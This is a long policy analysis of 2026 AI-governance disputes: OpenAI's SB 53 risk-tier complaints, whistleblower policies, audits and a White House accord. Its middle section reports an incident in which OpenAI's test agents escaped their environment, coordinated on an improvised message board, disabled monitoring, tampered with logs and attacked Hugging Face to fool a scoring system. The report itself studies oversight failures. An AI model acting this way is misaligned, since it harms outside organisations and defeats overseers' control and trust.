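In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI has promised to assess each new model in four categories and give it a risk tier from one to three in each, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The categories are cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

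OpenAI made this promise in May, in the Frontier Governance Framework. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards mentions a tier. The Midas Project also found no loss-of-control assessment, only weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

The text of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser than Forlini's description of it.

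| Subject | OpenAI's words | What they commit it to |
|---|---|---|
| Using tiers | "where appropriate and practicable" | Leaves room not to assign one |
| Accepting the remaining risk | "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | A review, with no exception stated |
| Loss of control | Tiers "remain exploratory", apart from self-improvement | Three tiers that OpenAI may change |
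| Harmful manipulation | "exploratory" | No tiers to assign |
| Publication | "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" | Publication at launch, but not necessarily of a tier |

OpenAI hasn't defined any tiers for harmful manipulation, so it could not have assigned one to any model. Forlini reports that the framework also lets OpenAI tailor safeguards "as appropriate" instead of fixing them for each tier. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample framework on METR's website, is firmer because it describes the safeguards that each tier requires.

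Only a narrower version of the complaint is therefore justified. OpenAI wrote, without qualification, that it reviews the tiers in every category before accepting a model's remaining risk, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. After three releases, readers still couldn't tell which tiers it had settled on, if any.

### OpenAI's reply, and the evidence in its favour

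OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also repeated its position from May that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation of our approach". OpenAI didn't say in its reply whether anyone had assigned Astra a tier.

The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical under the Preparedness Framework because, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tier 3 of the newer framework describes almost the same ability, so readers can work out the missing tier by comparing the two documents.

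Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no such category, although it does cover AI self-improvement, which is one part of loss of control. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. So OpenAI tested for some of the relevant behaviour, but a comparison with an earlier model doesn't show how dangerous either one is, particularly when the earlier model has no published tier.

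The two frameworks also set different thresholds for harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or grave injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model could pass an assessment under OpenAI's definition and still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

### Did OpenAI assess the risk?

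Published documents aren't enough to determine whether OpenAI assessed Astra against the loss-of-control tiers. The evidence would be in OpenAI's internal records, such as its test results, the advice of its Safety Advisory Group and the written justification that the framework requires whenever OpenAI accepts a model's risks. If the justification for Astra discusses the tiers, OpenAI did the assessment, but if it mentions only the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI probably skipped them.

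The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could ask for these records, and California's attorney general could subpoena them. The European AI Office may already have the answer in the model reports OpenAI sends it under the European code.

Outside testing is a poor way to check whether a company followed its own rules. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that METR's evaluation of how well GPT-5.6 Sol could act autonomously was inconclusive. Even a clear result would have established what the model could do without showing whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure.

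### Did it have to publish the result?

The evidence for these checks is already public, and the dispute is about what it means. OpenAI has promised to publish details. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that SB 53's transparency report must also summarise the assessments made under the company's framework and their results. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework for this purpose.

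If OpenAI assigned tiers, they were results of an assessment under its framework, and it is hard to see how a summary of the results could leave them out. If it didn't assign tiers, it has to rely on the phrase "where appropriate and practicable". That excuse is weak for cyberattacks, because OpenAI had just judged Astra against a nearly identical threshold. It is stronger for loss of control, because OpenAI had warned that the tiers were still exploratory. Harmful manipulation probably falls outside the legal duty, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include it.

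OpenAI could instead argue that an assessment under the Preparedness Framework counts as one under the newer document, since it wrote that the two together describe its practices. But if the older framework can satisfy the legal duty, OpenAI would find it harder to insist that the stricter promises in that framework aren't legally binding.

An analyst should also look beyond the system cards, because OpenAI reserved the right to publish details "in other reporting". If a separate transparency report included the tiers, most of the complaint would no longer hold.

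### Did it break the law?

Only a court can decide this, and only the attorney general can bring the case. The best candidate for a case is probably the loss-of-control assessment for Astra, because SB 53 covers that risk and no other OpenAI framework fills the gap. OpenAI would answer that its published alignment tests are the summary the law asks for. A judge would then have to decide how much detail a summary needs, which the law doesn't specify.

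The number of violations is also uncertain. If OpenAI did not substantially modify GPT-5.6 between the June preview and the July release, the two releases might count as one. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation before they passed the bill, so three violations would cost at most $3 million.

OpenAI's reply to the complaint carries some legal risk of its own, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers claims about compliance, as ZwillGen notes. The good-faith exception would protect OpenAI if its lawyers had reasonably concluded that the tiers were optional.

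### Earlier complaints

The Midas Project made a similar accusation in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it High for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

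OpenAI answered that its wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

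Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, thought the rule was clear, and Gallagher reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded the same. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if the company had corrected the framework before the release, rather than giving its interpretation in the safety report for the model that needed it.

The dispute with Google was over what counts as a new model. Google had promised new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. Google later said it had also done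 further safety evaluations and found the model safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which is plausible but unconfirmed. If Google did the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test, but users could not check the results during that week.

The complaint about Grok 4.5 depends less on interpretation. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released the model in July 2026 with no model card, system card or safety benchmarks, according to Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5*. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that The Midas Project argued this may have broken California law. SB 53 itself requires a transparency report, so vague wording in SpaceXAI's framework would be no defence. The company could rebut the charge by showing that it had published a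 report elsewhere by the release date.

SpaceXAI is also involved in a lawsuit that threatens such rules more widely, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes the lawsuit, called the company's chance of winning "probably pretty low".

### The attorney general's response

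When Nolan asked about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, the California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. At the end of September, about two weeks after the complaint over risk tiers, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) connects the subpoena to incidents involving OpenAI's models and adds that the office was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly.

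Bonta's lawsuit followed on November 16. The introduction to the California Department of Justice's complaint concerns unsafe testing and misleading assurances, not missing risk tiers. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair competition law that Bonta cites lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified.

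By early December 2026, Bonta had not publicly accepted or rejected any of the Midas Project's SB 53 complaints. His silence is weak evidence about their merits, because an office with limited staff might well prioritize a cyberattack over a missing table in a system card. But it leaves companies without guidance on how a regulator interprets phrases such as "where appropriate".

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The complaints so far fit that prediction. Outsiders based each one on a comparison of public documents, so they could notice a missing tier but couldn't tell whether a test had been run badly.

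### Why promise anything specific?

Because SB 53 relies on companies' own promises, it gives them a reason to word those promises vaguely. Critics can check whether a company kept a promise that says "we will assign a tier to every model." If the company adds "where appropriate," it can still assign the same tiers, with little risk of breaking its promise. Lawyers who think only about legal risk will always choose the vaguer wording.

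Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their most detailed promises outside the documents they wrote to comply with SB 53. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. OpenAI published its own compliance document three months after critics had used its Preparedness Framework to accuse the company of breaking the law, and put its legal department in charge of overseeing updates.

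An innocent explanation for the suspicious-looking timing is that OpenAI also needed a public summary of its practices for the European code, which covers risks that the Preparedness Framework doesn't. Neither company abandoned its more detailed policy. Two examples are too few to establish Gallagher's prediction that rules written by the companies themselves "will converge on the weakest rules".

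The fine is too small to be the main reason for caution, but subpoenas, bad publicity and a court order could cost a company far more. Moving a promise into a voluntary document doesn't remove those risks entirely, because consumer law treats a misleading assurance the same way in a blog post as in an SB 53 framework.

Companies may also prefer strict rules that bind their competitors too. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). One expert suggested that such rules could protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for them. That may be true, but the request also fits the simpler explanation that OpenAI is more willing to accept costly precautions if its rivals must take them too.

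Better auditing alone wouldn't solve the problem. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its compliance framework, because the framework is so easy to follow. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for providing only "disclosure of intentions". A state can require developers to make precise promises without choosing the technical thresholds itself, even if AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules.

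According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be as it implements SB 53. One modest option would be to require companies to explain their exceptions. If OpenAI decided that a loss-of-control tier was not "practicable" for Astra, it would have to say so in the transparency report and give its reasons.

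## Staff disclosures, incidents and court records

The documents a company publishes rarely show whether its staff ran a test badly or dismissed an alarm. Evidence of such failures usually comes from employees, victims, or courts and regulators that can demand the company's records. The company doesn't choose what this evidence contains, so analysts can use it to check the company's own statements.

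### What a sound whistleblowing policy contains

Under a sound whistleblowing policy, an engineer who believes her managers are hiding a bad test result from regulators can report this anonymously and still answer investigators' follow-up questions. If she suspects a senior executive, she can use a channel that bypasses that executive. Someone confirms receipt of her report within seven days and tells her within three months what the company is doing about it. The investigators understand the technology and don't work for the department she has accused. No confidentiality agreement can stop her from reporting a safety problem, and for at least a year after the investigation the company checks that nobody has punished her.

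The Future of Life Institute took these requirements from an international standard, guidelines from the International Chamber of Commerce and an EU directive, and added some specific to AI. It scored the nine companies in its Index from 0 to 10 on 29 items in five groups. A company got 0 wherever the institute found no information.

| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
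| Reporting channels and who may use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks on whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

Google's score of 9 for AI safety provisions looks like a mistake, because Google got full marks on all four items in that group. With a score of 10, Google would overtake Anthropic. The other five companies scored 1.0 or less.

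Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's published policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company hasn't published its broader internal policy on violations of law and company rules. Google and Meta describe reporting channels in their codes of conduct. xAI and Mistral say they protect whistleblowers or hear their concerns but haven't published the rules, and the institute found nothing on whistleblowing from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

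The individual items are more useful than the averages. Anthropic scored 0 on having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives or directors, an odd omission at a company whose founders hold so much power. Meta is drafting a procedure for reports about catastrophic risk, but the reports will ultimately go to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, who may be responsible for the problem.

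The institute's survey also asked companies 16 questions about whistleblowing. One listed five kinds of concern a policy might cover, and OpenAI ticked all except misleading outsiders about what its models can do. An OpenAI employee could probably still report such a deception as a violation of law. OpenAI also claimed the fullest level of protection for staff who go to outsiders, who in the survey included journalists, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting disclosures to the media.

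No company got any marks for measuring how many whistleblowing reports it receives, how it resolves them or whether the people who made them were satisfied. Some large companies in other industries, such as Volkswagen and Siemens, publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. Without such statistics, outsiders can't tell whether an AI company's staff trust its reporting channel or are afraid to use it.

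### What happens to people who speak up

The best-known dispute is between Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote the memoir *Careless People*. Meta said she had broken a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left. An emergency arbitration ruling now bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, with fines of $50,000 per breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. Her lawyer says he can't promote the book either.

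A Meta engineer deciding whether to criticise the company in public will probably pay more attention to those fines than to its code of conduct, even though the book isn't about testing dangerous models and the ruling applies to one person's contract. Meta scored 0 on whether it states that non-disparagement agreements can't prevent safety disclosures. Anthropic stopped using non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in 2024. OpenAI told the institute that it uses them only when both sides agree not to disparage each other, and that its confidentiality clauses don't restrict reports to regulators.

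Analysts need to treat individual complaints with care, because an employee can have a real grievance and still be wrong about why the company dismissed them. A senior saleswoman at Google in Britain said the company had made her redundant for reporting a manager. Google denied it, and a judge dismissed all three of her claims. An analyst who counted complaints without checking their outcomes would have counted hers against Google.

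Leaks have a different weakness, which is that the leaker chooses what to reveal. In July 2025, xAI staff gave Business Insider internal messages about a project in which the company asked more than 200 employees to record their faces to train the Grok chatbot. The staff were worried about how xAI would use their likenesses. The messages are good evidence about that project, but they don't show whether xAI's safety testing was better or worse than its treatment of staff.

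### Which staff California protects

California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing "covered employees" who tell the authorities that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. Illinois has adopted similar rules.

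The important limit is the definition of a covered employee, which includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A member of a safety team clearly qualifies, but a contractor or an engineer who maintains the test servers might not, although either could be the first to notice that a model had escaped.

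California's general whistleblower law already protects employees who report suspected violations of law to the government, so "illusion" is a little strong. The gap in protection is widest for someone outside the safety teams who wants to report a danger that breaks no law. Much of what AI companies do in testing falls into that category, as the state discovered in the summer of 2026.

### Who knew what before the Hugging Face attack

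In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, more than six weeks after OpenAI staff first saw signs of trouble.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) let readers reconstruct much of what people inside OpenAI knew. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds Hugging Face's account.

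| Date | Who knew what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information didn't reach the leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents using the message board | Let the test continue |
| July 5 | Security staff were dealing with an outage that agents had caused, but their leaders didn't know about the message board | Rebuilt the affected system, after which tests resumed |
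| July 16 | Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose | Told the public and law enforcement |
| July 17 | OpenAI knew of the attack but not of its own role | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI traced suspicious activity to its own agents and connected it to the attack | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | | Announced its responsibility |

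OpenAI's most serious failure in this sequence probably came on July 5, when the leaders who had to decide how to respond to the outage did not know about the message board. On-call staff had known about it for eight days, and another team for more than a month. The leaders treated the outage as a security fault in one system, when the larger problem was that agents had learned to work together to get around OpenAI's controls.

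The June 27 decision to let the test run is harder to judge fairly. It was a serious mistake in hindsight, but the staff were testing models on hacking, so some suspicious activity was normal. An outsider would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. OpenAI was inconsistent on this point, writing in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

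OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, on-call staff would have needed a reason to keep the June test running if the alert counted as severe.

A better whistleblowing policy would probably not have helped. Protection from retaliation helps employees who know they have something to report, but OpenAI describes people who failed to pass on information or didn't understand its importance. The rules for escalating ordinary technical problems mattered more.

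Hugging Face also helped OpenAI identify the source of the attack. Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realised that they were both investigating the same attack.

### What OpenAI had said about monitoring

OpenAI had warned of the danger in its answers to the Future of Life Institute, which stopped collecting evidence in early June. It wrote that a model with strong hacking abilities could be a risk inside the company even if nobody misused it, and that if such a model tended to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere, it "could plausibly succeed".

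In the same answers, OpenAI described a system that monitored "all standard internal coding agent deployments" for signs that a model was acting against its users' wishes. The system covered agents that staff used for their work. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors did not run on the hacking tests, where the models also had fewer safeguards than the public versions. The statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded from it that OpenAI was watching its most dangerous models. An analyst should have asked which deployments "standard" excluded.

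OpenAI says the monitoring it has now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already improved its monitors' ability to spot the kinds of behaviour it found in the incident, so the result doesn't show that the monitors available in early July would have done as well.

### What came out later, and who found it

OpenAI published far more about this incident than any law required. Its staff presented at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, and three weeks later the company released a 37-page technical report. It also gave two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including their private reasoning, and let them interview staff. Contrary to a common misunderstanding, the nonprofits' 91-page analysis found that the agents already had the answers to the hacking test and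 attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring system into accepting them.

But Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to July 13. That period includes the attack but none of the human decisions in the table above. The independent review is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did, while the account of what staff knew in May and June comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents, which might help show whether staff had encouraged the agents to win at any cost.

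Hugging Face is a useful independent source because it had its own records. It published a detailed analysis on July 29, almost a month before OpenAI's report. The company could describe the damage to its servers but couldn't see what had happened inside OpenAI.

In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers, an episode that OpenAI had not disclosed. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers used its edit history to rebuild pages that had since disappeared. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the omission the next day and promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard* adds that the company didn't answer when asked whether it had known about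 the posts before Reuters contacted it.

In October, OpenAI also reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for these reports, but the wiki posts show that outsiders can't assume its published incidents are a complete list.

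### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials concluded the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is hurt, so stolen passwords and private code don't qualify, no matter how many servers the agents take over.

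The law's rule on models that deceive their developers, which doesn't require an injury, might also have applied. The agents tampered with the logs of their own actions, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But the rule also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether the episode showed one.

SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish a transparency report on the model mainly responsible either, because the company never released that model. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

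OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would have to monitor for conduct that could both get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would meet this definition, but thousands of unwanted posts on a public wiki probably would not, because they expose nothing confidential. The agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems would not meet it either, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger rules on internal security.

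### What investigators are examining

In August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI to demand an explanation (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Some attorneys general also asked the company to preserve internal documents. Alabama issued a subpoena about what it called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The state has alleged this but not established it.

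California's lawsuit, filed in November, contains the most serious allegations. The California Department of Justice claims that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. The distinction is likely to matter in court, because missing the signs would be careless, but ignoring them would mean OpenAI knew about a danger and carried on. OpenAI's own timeline offers some support for both, since on-call staff saw a problem and let the test continue, while the leaders who handled the July outage apparently didn't know.

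The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, the Hugging Face attack was the worst known case of a recurring problem. But the number means little without knowing what counted as losing control. The incidents could all be attacks on other organisations, or most could be agents briefly opening a website they weren't supposed to visit. California says OpenAI has refused to provide the details.

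The state makes these claims "on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but hasn't yet proved. A complaint is one side's argument and omits whatever helps the other. OpenAI responded that it had published technical and independent reports, notified the organisations its agents had affected and strengthened its safeguards. A trial would be more informative than the complaint, because both sides would have to produce documents and witnesses would testify under oath.

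California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. It is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted only 80 losses of control as violations, the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company would together owe about $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. For accountability, an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than either sum.

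The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating. On October 14, it served OpenAI and Anthropic with civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. The *OpenAI Report Card* says the agency wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The demands are part of a wider inquiry into whether the biggest AI developers have broken consumer protection law by exposing their customers to harm.

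In demanding documents, the FTC is using its power to examine unfair or deceptive practices, so it can compare what the two companies told customers about safety with what their internal records show. Outside analysts would most like to make that comparison themselves, but the FTC usually keeps such records confidential, and the public may learn little unless the agency brings a case. The demand doesn't mean that either company has done anything wrong.

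### Executives' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

The lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, which produced the testimony about OpenAI's safety committee, also revealed some of the private investments of OpenAI's leaders. Before a trial, each side can demand relevant records from the other in a process called discovery. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which cites court filings and news reports, lists three relationships.

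| Company | Connection to OpenAI's leaders | Business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, a chipmaker | Chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo own shares | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the 2025 settlement |
| Helion Energy, a fusion company | Altman owns a stake worth about $1.7 billion | Talks about buying electricity |
| Sierra, an AI company | Its chief executive, Bret Taylor, chairs OpenAI's board | A "Frontier Partner" of OpenAI |

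In total, Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The website calls this a pattern of self-dealing, but the evidence it presents doesn't establish that. OpenAI needs a great deal of computing power and electricity, and it might have chosen the same suppliers even if nobody on its board had owned shares in them. To show self-dealing, critics would need evidence that OpenAI paid too much or that the people with a stake took part in the decision. The minutes of the board meetings that approved the contracts might contain such evidence.

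These financial stakes are a governance problem even if every contract was fair. Directors owe OpenAI loyalty, and D'Angelo's job includes supervising executives who, like him, have a financial interest in Cerebras. Someone who owns part of a chipmaker or a power company also gains when OpenAI expands quickly. The settlement lets directors consider only the mission in safety decisions. A director who opposed a pause to protect an investment in Cerebras would break that rule, but the violation would be very hard to prove.

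Musk owns a competing AI company, so his lawyers had a strong reason to look for embarrassing records. Their motives affect which records the public sees, though they don't make an ownership record less reliable. For example, the lawyers had no reason to publicise a contract that Altman had stayed out of. The conflicts of interest matter whether or not Musk's own claims have merit.

The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. A public share sale would also require OpenAI to describe its deals with insiders in a prospectus.

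### More scrutiny for OpenAI than for its rivals

Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI therefore has some basis for complaining that California has singled it out. The state can reply that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days, after weeks of warnings. But outsiders know about those warnings because OpenAI published them under pressure, and they know much less about when staff at Anthropic or Meta first noticed a problem.

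OpenAI also attracts lawsuits because it runs the most popular chatbot, it made promises as a nonprofit, and one of its founders now competes with it and can afford years of litigation. According to Newsday, at least eight states had sued it over alleged harm to children and other users before California did. Each case can produce more documents for critics to use in the next one. Google has never faced a trial about whether it abandoned a charitable mission, so its safety managers have not had to testify about that under oath.

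The imbalance is even greater for companies outside the United States. China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers, according to the Future of Life Institute. A DeepSeek employee who discovered a dangerous flaw would have few safe ways to report it, so the lack of complaints there is very weak evidence that the company handles such problems well.

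## Outside audits and board reviews

Leaks and lawsuits usually expose a company's internal records only after something has gone wrong. An external auditor examines such records routinely and reports whether the company follows its stated practices. Six developers have promised to hire an auditor by the end of 2026, but nobody has set a date for finishing an audit.

### What an auditor can do that a reader can't

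Outsiders could see that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gave no risk tiers, but they couldn't tell whether staff had assigned any. An auditor could read the written justification that OpenAI's framework requires and interview the people who approved it.

The auditor also needs a standard to judge the evidence against, because someone who decides afterwards what counts as good practice can excuse almost anything. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, draws a comparison with company accounts. Before the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standard way to verify companies' financial claims. Accounting rules and official oversight of auditors developed over decades, usually in response to a crisis or market failure.

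An auditor who reports only to the manager being audited may achieve very little, so it matters too that auditors have a duty to report to someone else. It also helps if a named person is responsible for the company's claims. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, chief executives of listed American companies have had to certify their companies' financial reports personally, which makes it harder for them to blame a subordinate for a false one.

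### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test might show that a model can break into a corporate network. A governance audit would examine what the company did with that result, including who saw it and whether any of them could have delayed the launch. Such an audit can find problems even when a model passes every test, for example that nobody at the company is required to read the results.

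In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because risk depends on its computing hardware and governance as well as its models, and a model can do harm without being released to the public. The Hugging Face attack six months later supports their argument, because testing only OpenAI's public models would not have revealed the warnings that failed to reach its leaders.

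The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mainly cover one system. At the next level, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend this second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and don't think the top two are feasible yet. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, so even a good audit today could miss something a company was determined to hide.

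Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that already assess AI developers, and would probably get more work if companies adopted its proposals. That is a reason to check their case for auditing against the record in other industries, which is mixed. Investors rely on audited accounts, but auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard.

### What outside reviewers have seen so far

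According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the same access as ordinary users. They mostly tested what models could do and paid much less attention to how companies managed risk. Their contracts were usually confidential, some system cards didn't name the evaluators, and developers could influence what evaluators examined and published.

A few reviews went further. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would commit sabotage, so it checked the company's reasoning as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their audit levels, where reviewers still depend heavily on the company's information. Three METR employees contributed to their paper, so this isn't a fully independent judgement of METR's work. Outsiders also reviewed the safety work behind OpenAI's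 gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download.

OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems too. A competitor has the expertise to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, but may be lenient with a company that is about to assess it in return.

Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. These fixes are good evidence that outside testing can improve a product, but they don't show whether anyone could have stopped a release if the developer had refused to make them. A few government projects have also tried deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and companies' internal documents.

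METR and Redwood Research had unusually good access after the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI limited their review to a week that excluded the earlier human decisions. When a company sets the scope of an audit, the auditor can miss the most important question even with access to extensive confidential material.

None of these reviewers tried to establish whether a company's directors could stop a dangerous release. Establishing this would require board papers and interviews with directors, and ideally an example of a disagreement between directors and management.

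### The September accord

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also calls its Accord on Super Intelligence, is about a page long. President Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Greg Brockman, not Sam Altman, signed for OpenAI. Amazon and Microsoft have safety frameworks but did not sign.

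webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed
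- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work
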